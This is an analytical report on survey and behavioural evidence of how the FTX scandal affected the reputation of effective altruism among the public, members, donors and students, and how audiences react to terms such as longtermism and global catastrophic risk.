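
Detecting a ten-point change would take about 390 people in each group. About 0.8% of respondents met the stringent standard in the 2024 wave, so Rethink Priorities would have to survey nearly 50,000 adults each time. It would be cheaper to identify people who know the movement once and then survey them repeatedly. In 2022 Rethink Priorities recontacted respondents who had ticked the term and asked about their attitudes in more detail. No results from surveying the same people again after the bankruptcy appear to be public.

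### People who know of both effective altruism and FTX

One difference in the 2025 data was statistically significant. Among respondents who met the stringent standard, those who had heard of FTX gave effective altruism an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 for those who had not (*p* = .008). Under the permissive standard, the averages were 4.5 and 5.5 (*p* = .01). The second comparison adds little to the first because the permissive group includes everyone in the stringent group.

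If the standard deviation of the ratings was about 1.6 points, which would be typical of a seven-point scale, the gap of 1.2 points is about three quarters of a standard deviation, half the 2023 estimate. The effect may have faded as people forgot the scandal, but more likely the 2023 figure was too high, since effects detected in very small samples tend to be overestimated. If the scale did have seven points, neutral would be 4, and people who knew of both were lukewarm on average rather than hostile.

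So the gap is probably real, but the scandal may not have caused it. People who recognise FTX may, for example, read more technology news and so see more criticism of the movement on other grounds.

Guessing is a second possible explanation for part of the gap. A few respondents who had never heard of FTX may have guessed what "effective altruism" meant and rated it highly, which would raise the average among people unaware of FTX even if the scandal had not lowered anyone else's ratings. Guessing cannot explain the whole gap, because the gap is slightly wider under the stringent standard, where guessing is harder.

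A third possibility is that FTX affected the average without changing anyone's mind. Suppose that two thirds of the people who know both names formed their opinion before the collapse and still rate the movement at 5.6, while the other third first heard of it through the fraud and rate it at 2. Their combined average would be 4.4, the observed figure. Jamie E and Moss warn against inferring that people who now like effective altruism would turn against it if they learned about FTX. They point out that many people with negative views may have encountered the movement mainly or only through the scandal.

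This third case is still damage, since people who would have had no opinion now have a bad one. But the movement now has to reach strangers who know it only from a fraud case and have never heard its ideas, whereas if it had lost supporters, it would have to win back people who understood those ideas.

The nine respondents who mentioned FTX in 2024 are better evidence that the scandal affected opinions of effective altruism than the difference in averages is, because they brought it up themselves when asked only what effective altruism meant. If people who mention FTX had the same 38% chance of feeling negative as the stringent group, all nine would feel negative in about one in 6,000 samples. For at least some Americans, the scandal is clearly part of what the name means. It is unknown how many of them would otherwise have liked the movement.

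Rethink Priorities could test the news-reading explanation with data it already has. Pulse also asks about Sam Altman, whom people are likely to know from technology news. If respondents who recognise Altman but not FTX rate the movement as low as those who recognise FTX, news reading is the better explanation. If they rate it about as high as everyone else, FTX is the better explanation. Each group has so few respondents that the result would be imprecise even if both waves were combined.

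### How strangers to the movement rate a description of it

Most people who have never heard of effective altruism react positively to Rethink Priorities' short description of it, which they rate at the end of each Pulse survey. In 2024, 64% reacted positively and 9% negatively. In 2025, 57% reacted positively, 36% neutrally and 7% negatively.

Rethink Priorities calls the drop small but statistically detectable. The survey waves include thousands of people who don't know the movement, so they can reveal shifts that would go undetected among those who do. The negative share did not rise, so people moved from approval to indifference. The decline appeared in almost every demographic group and was largest among Republicans, older people and those with less formal education. Positive reactions fell from 59% to 50% among Republicans and from 73% to 67% among Democrats. In 2025, 10% of Republicans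 and 4% of Democrats reacted negatively.

FTX probably didn't cause the decline. The description doesn't mention FTX, the people rating the description didn't know the movement, and fewer Americans recognised FTX in 2025 than in 2024. The second wave began in February 2025, weeks after a change of administration, and opinions on any of the causes in the description (global poverty, factory farming and artificial intelligence) could have shifted for political reasons. Two waves are too few to tell a trend from a temporary dip.

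YouGov's polls show how far opinion of the philosophy can diverge from opinion of its most famous follower. Both polls defined effective altruism as using evidence and reasoning to do the most good possible with given resources. In November 2022, a week after the bankruptcy, YouGov found that 61% approved of this philosophy, 15% disapproved and 24% weren't sure. The same questionnaire asked about Bankman-Fried, whom 16% viewed favourably and 26% unfavourably. By October 2023, approval of the philosophy had risen to 67%, slightly more than sampling error would usually produce. Over the same period his ratings worsened to 13% favourable and 37% unfavourable. (YouGov's article attaches these two labels the wrong way round, but introduces the figures as a decline.)

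Neither pollster, in describing effective altruism, mentioned that its best-known donor was a convicted fraudster or that some of its members put the far future ahead of present needs. In reply to the reader who had asked about knowledge and liking, the *Pulse 2024* researchers noted that people who didn't know the movement were responding to "only one particular presentation of EA". They also cautioned against comparing these people with those who already know it, because the two groups differ in education, age and much else.

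In 2025, people who knew effective altruism were more likely than those who didn't to feel positive about it (65–70% against 57%), but also three to four times as likely to feel negative (20–28% against 7%). Few people who knew it were neutral. Familiarity seems to go with firmer opinions in both directions, a pattern that a simple worsening of opinion would not produce.

It is harder to judge whether 65–70% is a good score. A reader of the 2025 report pointed out that Pulse didn't measure how much people like the Gates Foundation or any other organisation on its lists. Charities and movements for doing good may all score well on this kind of question.

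### How many Americans know the movement and dislike it

In 2025, between 1% and 2% of adults knew effective altruism by the permissive standard, and between 20% and 28% of those who knew it felt negative about it. Multiplying these shares implies that 0.2% to about 0.6% of adults, or between half a million and a million and a half people, both knew the movement and felt negative about it. A direct count from the 2024 survey gives a similar result, with about 16 of 4,890 respondents (0.3%) in this group.

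Even fewer people tie their dislike to FTX. Nine people, or 0.18% of the 2024 sample, mentioned it when defining effective altruism. Accounting only for sampling error, the true share could be between about 0.1% and 0.35%. Most people who connect the two might not say so in a definition, but even if the real share were three times the 0.18% observed, only about one adult in 200 would hold the scandal against the movement.

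Opponents of effective altruism would still make up only about 4% of adults even if YouGov's 22% were accurate and everyone in that group who did not approve of the movement, including those who weren't sure, counted as an opponent. Most of that 4% probably couldn't say what the movement is.

So any dislike of effective altruism that the scandal caused can have had very little effect on national opinion about AI. But the estimate can't measure hostility among the few journalists, officials and donors whose opinions matter most. It also doesn't measure how strongly people feel, or whether they would discount a warning about AI because it came from an effective altruist.

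Opinion could also change quickly if more people learned of Bankman-Fried's connection to effective altruism. At least 18% of adults, or more than 45 million people, say they know his name but can't describe the philosophy he followed. No published survey appears to have measured the effect of articles like Strom's, which explain the connection.

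## Damage among members, donors, students and professional circles

Many of the people closest to effective altruism revised their opinion of it after FTX, and they had far more reason to do so than the public. Members became less satisfied and less trusting, and some stopped using the name. Most of the movement's counts of donors, pledges and readers stopped growing or fell for about two years. It is harder to tell how much of this was due to reputational damage, because the collapse also removed funding and halted recruitment campaigns.

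### What members said in December 2022

Rethink Priorities regularly surveys people involved in the movement, and its 2022 EA Survey was already open when FTX failed. In December, it worked with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences, newsletter and forum, to add questions about the crisis. *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, by Moss and Sleegers, reports answers from 1,312 people. Of these, 1,012 were taking the main survey, and 300 answered a separate survey meant for people who had already completed it.

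Respondents rated their satisfaction with the community from 1 to 10, then recalled how satisfied they had been at the start of November. The average fell by 0.54 points and the median fell from 8 to 7. Because later events can distort memories, the researchers also compared ratings given on different days of the main survey. These ratings also fell after the collapse, among both more and less engaged members. *How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?* gives the drop as 0.5 to 1 point, which presumably covers both methods.

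The crisis gave members more concerns about the movement's institutions and people than about its principles. It gave 58% of them concerns about the organisations that run the movement, 55% about the community and its norms, and 48% about the leaders of those organisations. For the movement's principles, 25% said it had given them concerns and 66% said it had not. In a separate question, 31% said they had lost substantial trust in the movement's public figures and leaders. And 38% said they were less likely to associate with effective altruism.

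Members who prioritized global poverty and mental health were more concerned on every question than those who prioritized longtermist causes. The most engaged members worried less about the principles but more about the leaders. One reader feared that the movement would shrink to its longtermist core, because less engaged members were more eager for the community to change. But that difference was small, roughly 4.2 versus 3.7 on a seven-point scale, and satisfaction fell by similar amounts in all the groups the researchers compared.

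### Whether half a point is a lot

Moss and Sleegers call the fall in satisfaction statistically significant but small. A reader of the 2023 compilation thought it was big. In that reader's experience, scales like this one only produce averages between about 7 and 9.5, because people who would answer 3 have usually left and don't fill in member surveys. If so, the drop of 0.54 points is more than a fifth of the 2.5-point usable range.

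The 7-to-9.5 range is one person's impression, but the case for a large effect doesn't depend on it. In reply, the researchers broke down the answers of the 951 people who had given both ratings. Satisfaction fell for 43% of them, stayed the same for 53% and rose for 4%. Two thirds of those whose rating fell lowered it by a single point, and about one in nine lowered it by three or more. The researchers summarised this as a "probability of superiority", which counts everyone who was more satisfied before the crisis and half of those who didn't change:

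42.7% + ½ × 53.2% = 69.3%.

A figure of 50% would mean no overall shift. The researchers put 69.3% at roughly 0.7 standard deviations.

A different calculation gives less than half of that. *EA Survey 2022* reports a standard deviation of about 1.7 points in members' ratings, and dividing the 0.54-point drop by 1.7 gives about 0.3. The smaller number compares the drop with how much members differ from one another, and the larger one compares it with how much individual members changed. Both are fair descriptions, because the drop was modest relative to the ordinary spread of opinion in the movement, but about ten people lowered their ratings for each one who raised theirs.

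The damage is harder to call small in the answers about trust and association. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* calls the 38% alarming, criticises the survey's summary for leaving it out, and points out that half of those people agreed or strongly agreed, rather than choosing the mildest form of agreement. Large majorities still tended to trust CEA, 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy, and 47% thought the community had responded well to the crisis, while 21% disagreed.

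The direction of the sample's bias is unclear. About 80% of those offered the FTX questions agreed to answer, close to the 83% who had accepted other optional questions earlier, so the subject itself deterred few people. But angry members may have been especially keen to respond, and people who had already left the movement probably never saw the survey. The survey also closed on 1 January 2023, before a sexual misconduct case, a controversy over an old email of Bostrom's, and allegations that leaders had been warned about Bankman-Fried.

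### A year later

Rethink Priorities surveyed 398 members between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024 and found an average satisfaction of 6.77, compared with 6.99 soon after FTX collapsed. The difference of 0.22 points is small (95% interval 0.05 to 0.41) and may partly reflect who took part, since members who came through an emailed invitation were more satisfied than those who came from elsewhere, mostly the EA Forum. In October 2023 Ben West, then CEA's interim managing director, had predicted that members' opinions would instead turn out to have moved back towards their level before FTX.

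Respondents recalled being 0.27 points less satisfied after the collapse than they were now. But among those whose earlier answers the researchers could look up, the average rating was 7.4 in 2022, while the average they now remembered was 6.9. Rethink Priorities suggests that they were thinking of a low point some time in 2023, when more had come out. Misremembering would explain the difference equally well. That possibility is also a reason for some caution about the 0.54-point drop, although people had to think back only a month or two for that estimate.

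By then FTX was one of several grievances. Of the 304 people who wrote reasons for dissatisfaction, 13% named it as a very important one. More named the way the movement chooses between causes (22%), its leadership (20%) or its record on diversity and inclusion (19%). Some of the complaints about leadership may have started with FTX, so the 13% probably understates the scandal's part in members' discontent.

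The survey also asked what people had stopped doing:

| Change reported by members, winter 2023–24 | Share |
|---|---|
| Stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas | 31% |
| Temporarily stopped promoting it | 15% |
| Stopped engaging with its online spaces | 7% |
| Permanently stopped promoting it | 6% |
| Stopped working on any of its projects | 4% |
| Stopped donating | 3% |

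Nearly a third of members still held the ideas but had stopped using the name. Most of the other changes were common only among members whose satisfaction was below the middle of the scale, but satisfied members gave up the name too. This looks more like tactics than disillusionment. It shows that members expected the name to put other people off, but it is weak evidence of whether it did. The figures for the rarer changes are surely underestimates, since anyone who had cut all ties was unlikely to answer the survey.

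The EA Survey ran again in 2024. The results 80,000 Hours has quoted from it cover how people got involved and what helped them have an impact, so they don't show whether satisfaction recovered.

### Pledges, donors and readers

People's behavior is better evidence than their reported feelings, and the movement publishes a good deal of data on it. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?*, written anonymously in October 2023, collects the public figures for CEA's newsletter and forum; EA Funds, which takes donations for pooled funds; and Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give away 10% of their income.

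| Measure | Before the collapse | By September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletter subscribers | Gaining 289 a month | Losing 153 a month |
| New Giving What We Can pledges | – | About 70% below 2022 |
| Monthly donors to EA Funds | Above the previous year in every month since 2017 | 20% below the previous year |
| Logged-in forum users each month | Up 143% in a year (October 2022) | No change in a year (August) |
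| Visits to the movement's introductory web page | – | Lowest since records began in 2017 |

EA Funds usually had 36% more donors in December than in November, but in December 2022 it had only 6% more. Visits to the movement's home page almost doubled in the month of FTX's bankruptcy, but the interest didn't last. By March 2023, Google searches for effective altruism were no more frequent than in early 2022, and more of the related searches were hostile.

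CEA later found a mistake in its newsletter data and said that subscriptions had been flat since mid-2023 rather than falling steadily. The correction added about 600 subscribers to the September total. If the post's average ended with that total, the newsletter lost closer to 85 subscribers a month than 153. That would still be a clear break with two and a half years of growth.

The 70% fall in pledges is based partly on inferred monthly figures. For April to September 2023, the author subtracted the number of pledgers at the end of March from the total on Giving What We Can's website, then spread the difference of 131 evenly over the six months. But Giving What We Can's *2023–2024 Impact evaluation* counts about 600 new pledges for the whole of 2023. If both figures were right, the other six months must have brought in about 470, even though January was a very poor month. More likely, the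 two sources count pledges differently. For instance, if the website drops people who withdraw, the subtraction gives only the net gain.

A rougher but safer estimate is that new pledges in 2023 were about half the yearly average for 2020 to 2022. According to the evaluation, pledge growth in 2023 and 2024 was about 40% below that average. There were about 600 new pledges in 2023 and 900 in 2024, or 750 a year, so the earlier average must have been around 1,250. The fall from 2022 alone may have been steeper, because MacAskill's book brought in many pledgers that year.

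80,000 Hours had a much better time. Its web traffic, podcast listening and applications for career advice dipped in the first half of 2023 and had recovered by the third quarter. Over the full years there was no dip at all:

| 80,000 Hours | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours spent with its content | 446,000 | 531,000 | 579,000 |
| Applications for career advice | 5,663 | 7,949 | 9,444 |
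| Newsletter subscribers | 279,000 | 429,000 | 563,000 |

It also spent $4.8 million on advertising and sponsorship between 2023 and mid-2025, so its growth doesn't prove that interest would have held up without that spending. The growth does show that, after the scandal, advertising could still reach many people who wanted advice on doing good with their careers.

### Why the counts fell

The October 2023 post gives two reasons for holding FTX responsible. The measures changed direction at almost exactly the time of the collapse, and they did so together. Both are good reasons to think that FTX caused the change, but much weaker reasons to think that it did so by damaging effective altruism's reputation.

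Luke Freeman, who led Giving What We Can at the time, commented under the post that the number of new pledgers per day had indeed dropped sharply in mid-November. But around then, the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed Giving What We Can, also told his team to pause its campaigns for the end-of-year giving season, when pledges normally peak. The pause was part of the board's legal response to the crisis. CEA and other organisations cut back their outreach as well, and FTX's foundation stopped giving altogether. Some people may therefore not have pledged that December because FTX's collapse meant nobody asked them to, rather than because they thought worse of the movement.

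The measures also aren't all independent. An 80,000 Hours employee pointed out that people mostly find the newsletter through the introductory web page. The decline in visits to that page may therefore explain the decline in subscriptions.

Some of the slowdown began before FTX collapsed. Visits to the introductory page were already falling in the first half of 2022. Donations to EA Funds in the first nine months of 2023 were 23% below the same months of 2022 and 57% below those of 2021. They had therefore fallen more steeply, by about 44%, between those months of 2021 and 2022, before the collapse. Some decline was likely in any case, because 2021 was an exceptionally good year for donations and MacAskill's book brought exceptional attention in the second half of 2022.

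The wider economy explains the level of giving better than it explains the sudden break. Bitcoin had lost about two thirds of its value by October 2022, and American inflation had been climbing since the spring of 2021. Freeman said that large donations had been shrinking since early 2022 as markets fell. These trends don't explain why the number of donors began to fall in the last weeks of 2022, or why forum readership fell.

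The best evidence that reputation mattered is Freeman's description of how his members behaved. Giving What We Can depends on pledgers persuading other people, and he found both ordinary and prominent pledgers less willing to do so after FTX collapsed. Some people who had been close to signing backed away. He blamed the controversies that followed as well as FTX. He thought the post had overstated the damage but was broadly right that most people in the movement underestimated it. His account fits the survey in which 31% of members had stopped using the name, and the people who turned away were those who knew the movement well.

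The damage may have been worse than the counts indicate. Public interest in AI jumped in 2023, and effective altruism, which had been warning about AI for years, might have expected to grow quickly. One commenter compared the movement to a company whose shares stay flat while the rest of its industry rises by a third. But people newly interested in AI could also have gone straight to organisations that work only on AI.

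### Where the measures stand in 2025 and 2026

The decline lasted into 2024, when it was partly deliberate, and then reversed. *Stewardship*, CEA's strategy for 2025 and 2026, says that in 2024 the organisation "explicitly deprioritized trying to grow the EA community" so that it could rebuild its foundations. It describes the new push for growth as the first concerted effort since FTX.

*CEA is growing again* (Li, 2026) reports that the number of people taking part in CEA's programmes rose by 20–25% in 2025, above the target of 7.5–10%, after two years of moderate decline. Attendance at its main conferences rose from 2,294 to 2,943. The newsletter had about 58,700 subscribers in September 2023 and close to 64,000 by early 2026. The forum has not recovered to the same degree. About 11,400 people logged in during 2025, 1% more than in 2024. CEA chose these measures itself and increased its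 marketing spending, though marketing was still only 4% of its budget.

New pledges have followed a similar path, from about 600 in 2023 to almost 900 in 2024 and 1,080 in 2025. By the estimate above, the 2025 figure was still about 14% below the 2020 to 2022 average. Giving What We Can's *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026) sets a target of roughly 1,500 for 2026, which Klijnstra says would about match the organization's best year. Members seem to be recruiting again. Giving What We Can's *What we achieved together* (2025) names referrals from friends and family, which Freeman had earlier seen dry up, as the largest identifiable source of growth in 2024.

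This quick recovery suggests that FTX did not permanently ruin the name for people who might join. The numbers rose as outreach resumed, so the pause in outreach may have caused much of the slump, but fading memories of the scandal could also explain the rise. None of these figures covers the period since September 2026, when the administration began attacking the movement by name.

### Students

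The movement recruits many of its members at universities, so a bad reputation on campus would harm it more than one among the general public. The main study is the 2022–23 student survey. Of the 233 students who had come across effective altruism, 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what it meant or where and when they had first heard of it.

*How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?* first counted 18 students who connected the FTX scandal with effective altruism, which one reader calculated as 7.7% of those who knew the movement. The compiler then corrected the count to 13, because the other five had never encountered effective altruism. Presumably those five had heard of the scandal and guessed at a connection, or learned of one without counting it as an encounter with the movement. With 13 students in a sample of 233, the true share could be anywhere from about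 3% to 9%.

Only 9% of students who had encountered the movement mentioned FTX when asked what it was. Students could mention FTX without holding it against the movement, and some who didn't mention it may have minded a good deal. The survey ended in February 2023, eight months before the trial began.

Student group organisers were not very worried about how their groups were perceived on campus. When CEA asked some of them in May 2023 how concerned they were, the average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Only two mentioned FTX, both to say that they had seen no effect, although one thought that might change in the autumn. These organisers had stayed on, and they mostly met students willing to talk to them, but their answers probably do rule out widespread open hostility, which they could hardly have missed. The compilation offers a guess that students who disliked the brand were more likely to be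 reacting to its links with the technology industry, or to the idea of earning to give, than to FTX.

### Policy staff, AI researchers, journalists and large donors

None of the surveys described so far sampled government officials, AI researchers, journalists or major donors. In 2023 a reader of the compilation asked whether anyone planned to study groups such as machine-learning researchers and the Bay Area technology scene, and suspected that their opinion of the movement was much worse than the public's. The compiler knew of no such plans, and said people had various theories but little data about how AI safety projects should present themselves to AI researchers. By then Rethink Priorities had questioned some better-educated and better-informed groups, but it had done part of that work for private clients and wasn't sure it could publish the details. As a result, most of the publicly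 available evidence about how these groups see the movement is testimony.

The compilation repeats the claim that policy staff were unusually spooked by FTX and calls it plausible. West was more doubtful, guessing that effective altruists who work in policy overestimate how much people outside the movement care about its dramas. Both views are guesses by insiders, and both could be right if a few officials cared a great deal and the rest barely noticed.

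People raising money for the Effective Ventures charities reported that a couple of significant donors had become more cautious about funding the growth of the movement, a few others were giving more to make up for the loss of FTX's money, and most had changed little. One organisation had seen donor interest increase. The compiler's best guess was that fundraising for particular causes had hardly suffered, while fundraising for the movement itself had suffered mildly to moderately. If that is right, a donor wary of effective altruism could still fund work on AI risk. But these are fundraisers' impressions of donors who were still in contact with them.

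The strongest testimony of continuing harm comes from an organiser at Effective Altruism Netherlands, who wrote that friendly organisations had said outright that they did not want to be publicly associated with it because of its name. According to the organiser, the name had become a serious drawback with the people those organisations depended on, particularly in the United States. The organiser accepted that few people know of the movement and that most who do think well of it, but did not want anyone to conclude that the movement had no reputational problem.

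The organiser's account is first-hand and more specific than a general worry about the brand, but it is impossible to check because the organiser declined to name the organisations or say how many there were. It also doesn't clearly point to FTX as the cause. Asked where the problem was worst, the organiser named two groups of very online Americans, the supporters of faster AI development and the "woke" side, and each has its own quarrel with effective altruism that is unrelated to Bankman-Fried. The testimony does explain how a name can do harm even when polls show little sign of it. An organisation choosing its partners thinks about a handful of funders and officials, and an objection from one of them may be enough to deter it.

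The movement's own institutions have acted as if the reputational damage were real. *Stewardship* lists "improving the EA brand" among the conditions for lasting growth. 80,000 Hours left Effective Ventures in April 2025 and expected to gain "legal, financial, and reputational independence", though the legal troubles that followed FTX would have given it reason to leave even if the association had not hurt its reputation. Its revised career guide discusses Bankman-Fried as a cautionary tale about earning to give.

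## How people react to the terms longtermism, existential risk and global catastrophic risk

By early 2024, nearly a third of the effective altruism movement's members had stopped saying "EA" while still promoting its ideas, so they needed other words. The main candidates were "longtermism", "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk", which means a risk of worldwide disaster, whether or not it could end humanity. In surveys, people like the term "global catastrophic risk" much better than "longtermism". FTX explains very little of this, because hardly any respondents know what longtermism is, and because "existential risk" was already less popular than "global catastrophic risk" before FTX failed.

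### A test from before the collapse

In 2022, effective altruists were arguing over which idea to present first to newcomers. The writer Scott Alexander favoured existential risk over longtermism. A psychology professor in the same debate agreed that existential risk grabbed more attention, but guessed that many people would respond better to hopeful visions of the future than to alarm, and wanted somebody to test this. MacAskill, who was promoting *What We Owe the Future*, cited Rethink Priorities' tests of several names for the danger, in which "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" had done a fair amount better than "existential risk".

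People gave these ratings before November 2022, so the fraud at FTX cannot explain why "existential risk" was the weaker phrase. The good ratings for "long-term risk" suggest that the words "long term" don't put people off by themselves.

MacAskill also said that longtermism and existential risk got similarly good reactions from educated members of the public, who had read whole messages. Another member objected that the most popular of those messages were mostly about risk. In 2024, a national sample of Americans rated the terms alone and clearly preferred "existential risk reduction" to "longtermism". The two results aren't comparable because the people and the material differed, so they don't show whether FTX damaged longtermism in between.

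MacAskill gave the order of the three names but not the scores or the number of participants, which is typical of the early research. According to Manifund's *Testing responses to “effective altruism”, “longtermism”, “existential risk” etc*, an appeal for donations to fund public tests, private clients had commissioned more than 80% of the survey team's projects. David Moss, who manages the team, explained under the appeal that many organisations have some use for broad tests, but none needs the results badly enough to pay for them alone. Small donors and then Open Philanthropy paid for the tests.

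### Names, descriptions and both together

Rethink Priorities published the first results in 2024. In the American part, researchers randomly assigned about 2,100 adults to three groups. One group (690 people) rated names, another (696) rated descriptions without the names, and the third (710) rated names and descriptions together. Everyone used a seven-point scale from "Dislike a great deal" to "Like a great deal". The researchers told the names-only group that they could rate terms they didn't know, and asked them not to look anything up.

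The list covered effective altruism, effective giving, high impact giving, existential risk reduction, global catastrophic risk reduction, existential security, global priorities research and longtermism. It also included "positive action", a vague phrase that few people would object to, as a benchmark.

Comparing three groups helps distinguish problems that look alike in an ordinary poll. If a name has bad associations, people should rate the description lower when the name is attached. If people dislike the idea, they should rate the description poorly even when they don't see the name. If the name is merely obscure, many people should give neutral answers when they see it alone and rate it higher when it is explained.

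Most of the names seemed obscure. People liked them substantially less on their own than they liked the descriptions, whether or not a description came with a name, mainly because more people chose the neutral answer when they saw only a name. The exceptions were "positive action", "effective giving" and "high impact giving", which are easy to guess the meaning of and were about as popular without an explanation as with one.

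Global catastrophic risk reduction was nearly as popular as the two "giving" names, although its name is long and describes something frightening. Existential security was rated fairly low, and longtermism lower still. Descriptions raised the ratings of nearly every poorly rated term except longtermism, which was distinctly unpopular in all three groups. When the researchers asked people to choose their favourite and least favourite terms, longtermism was the most common least favourite and was chosen least often as the favourite.

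The people who read only the description of longtermism never saw the word. They gave low ratings to the claim that influencing the future, "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away", is a key moral priority, so they can't have been reacting to the word's sound or to anything they had heard about longtermists. This is the best single piece of evidence about why longtermism is unpopular, and it suggests that people dislike the view itself.

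Longtermism may have scored low partly because of how it was described. Endorsing the description means endorsing a ranking of moral priorities, whereas most of the other descriptions are of a field or movement that does something useful. People can welcome work on pandemics without deciding how much it matters compared with everything else, but they can't easily do that with longtermism. A description about protecting people's grandchildren might have scored much higher.

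### One description under two names

Existential risk reduction and global catastrophic risk reduction had the same description, as a field that seeks to reduce risks from pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and dangerous technology that "place civilization at risk". In the group that saw names and descriptions together, each person saw only one of the two names, chosen at random. Any difference in the ratings would come from the name alone, which makes this the cleanest test of a label in the report.

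Rethink Priorities doesn't list a difference between these two groups among its findings, but the test was small. Even if 355 of the 710 people had seen each name, the test could have detected only differences of about a fifth of a standard deviation or more. The actual groups were probably smaller, because each person rated only five descriptions and the researchers avoided showing anyone two that were very similar. The word "existential" is therefore unlikely to lower ratings much once people know what the field does, but a small effect could have gone undetected.

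These terms usually appear without a description in newspaper headlines and institute names, so the ratings of the names alone also matter. But the people in the names-only group saw all the terms together, which may have exaggerated the differences between the terms' ratings.

The shared description fits "global catastrophic risk" better than "existential risk", since it mentions neither extinction nor the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The ratings therefore show how people react to the term "existential risk" when it introduces a list of ordinary-sounding disasters, not how they feel about extinction. Some of the descriptions in the report's first study did mention extinction.

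### Longtermism against AI safety in Britain

The British part of the report compared broad ideas with specific causes. About 1,200 UK adults rated AI safety, pandemic preparedness, global catastrophic risk reduction, effective altruism, effective giving, climate change action and longtermism, each presented with a description. The researchers weighted the answers to match the adult population, including how people had voted in the 2024 general election.

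AI safety, pandemic preparedness and global catastrophic risk reduction were the most popular. Effective altruism, effective giving and climate change action came slightly behind, at about the same level as one another, and longtermism was far below. Replying to a reader who wanted to know how large the differences were, the researchers gave four of the averages and how often people would be expected to prefer AI safety:

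| Item | Average rating | Probability that AI safety rates higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | – |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | about 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | about 78% |

The last column shows the probability of superiority, which counts each tie as half. Rethink Priorities also used this measure to compare members' satisfaction before and after FTX. The researchers interpreted the 78% to mean that about 78% of people would be expected to rate AI safety higher than longtermism. The actual share may be smaller, since many people give two items the same rating on a seven-point scale. If 30% rated them equally, 63% would have preferred AI safety and 7% longtermism, because 63 plus half of 30 is 78. In either case, only a small minority preferred longtermism.

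If ratings follow a bell curve, 78% corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 standard deviations, 61% to about 0.4 and 51% to almost nothing. The first gap is very large for a survey about wording. The researchers estimated that about 70% of people would choose even effective giving, the next lowest item, over longtermism if they had to pick one.

If the scale runs from 1 to 7, an average of 4.75 is above the midpoint of 4, so the typical British respondent mildly favoured longtermism but liked everything else more. The reader who asked about the averages suggested adding something that everybody agrees is mediocre, such as "effective lawnmowing", to show what a bad score looks like. The researchers agreed that this would help. Without such an item, 4.75 could be how people rate any worthy-sounding cause they don't quite understand.

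People were also most interested in learning more about global catastrophic risk reduction, closely followed by AI safety. Longtermism came last again. Pandemic preparedness did relatively badly on this question even though people liked it, perhaps because they felt they had heard enough about pandemics since Covid-19.

Longtermists spend much of their effort on AI safety and pandemics, which were two of the most popular items. Rethink Priorities suggested that it might be better to promote these causes on their own, or as global catastrophic risk reduction, than through longtermism. If the British ratings are right, people who warn about AI lose no support by using the phrase "global catastrophic risk", but they lose a lot by basing the warning on the moral importance of the far future.

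Younger people in both countries were somewhat warmer towards longtermism than older people, though they too preferred the other items. In the American study, this trend depended on the youngest and oldest groups, which were small.

### The authors' cautions, and bets that went wrong

Rethink Priorities called these studies pilots and warned readers not to change their minds too much until the studies had been repeated with more versions of each description. The samples could reliably detect only fairly large differences. The questions were also abstract, and someone who likes a phrase in a survey may not join a mailing list. The researchers planned to test realistic adverts, with each person seeing only one. An unpopular name also doesn't show that every longtermist argument would fail, since their earlier tests had found big differences between messages.

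Everyone in the British study rated every item, so the ratings may partly reflect comparisons between items. A view about the next thousand years probably seems more remote beside AI and pandemics than it would on its own. The researchers said they would need to show different people different items to estimate how many people would turn away from a website about longtermism.

None of this makes the results obvious in hindsight. Before publishing, the researchers opened six questions on Manifold, a site where people bet on future events and unpublished results. The bettors got four of them wrong:

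| Who would like what more? | Bettors' favourite | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK: effective giving or AI safety | Effective giving (72%) | AI safety |
| UK: effective altruism or global catastrophic risk reduction | Effective altruism (67%) | Global catastrophic risk reduction |
| UK: effective giving or pandemic preparedness | Effective giving (62%) | Pandemic preparedness |
| UK: interest in learning about AI safety or pandemic preparedness | Pandemic preparedness (67%) | AI safety |
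| US: the term "existential security" or "global catastrophic risk reduction" | Global catastrophic risk reduction (67%) | Global catastrophic risk reduction |
| US: the term "longtermism" or "existential risk reduction" | Existential risk reduction (70%) | Existential risk reduction |

Bettors in the market *Would UK respondents like “effective giving” or “AI safety” more?* put 72% on the wrong answer, although they could read how the researchers had chosen the sample and worded the items. Bettors were wrong on four of the six questions, but six are too few to show that such guesses are worthless. At those odds, perfectly calibrated bettors would expect about four right answers, and would get two or fewer about one time in eleven. The mistakes were also related, since three of the four came from assuming that the British would rather hear about charity than about disasters. Nor were the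 questions picked at random, because the researchers had opened markets only on differences they already knew to be statistically significant.

People interested enough in effective altruism to bet on these questions underestimated how much the public likes work on catastrophic risks. If people who speak about AI make the same mistake, they may be softening their warnings unnecessarily.

### Taglines for effective altruism

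Small changes in wording can matter a good deal even when none of the words has a controversial history. *Framing EA* (Moss, 2025) describes tests of phrases that the Centre for Effective Altruism was considering for the movement's main website. In the first survey, 1,453 US adults rated how much each phrase made them want to learn more about effective altruism, and how much it sounded like something they would support. Taglines containing "do good better" or "doing good better" did consistently worse than the others.

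The researchers had noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, and the taglines differed in other ways, so they ran another survey of 1,006 people using matching pairs, such as "A framework for doing the most good" and "A framework for doing good better". The versions with "the most good" again did considerably better, on both questions and in both pairs. In the second survey, Moss found no sign that the effect differed between men and women, students and others, or younger and older people.

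"Doing good better" is also the title of MacAskill's 2015 book about effective altruism, but few respondents can have been thinking of the book, because the public barely knows his name. One reader suggested that the phrase implies people are currently doing good badly, which makes them defensive, whereas "the most good" gives them an interesting question to think about. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it shows how a phrase can lose support without a scandal.

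The noun used to describe effective altruism mattered much less. Calling it a "philosophy" or "movement" made people slightly more curious about it than calling it a "project" or "research field" did. Among longer sentences, people preferred those that mentioned time and money as well as doing good.

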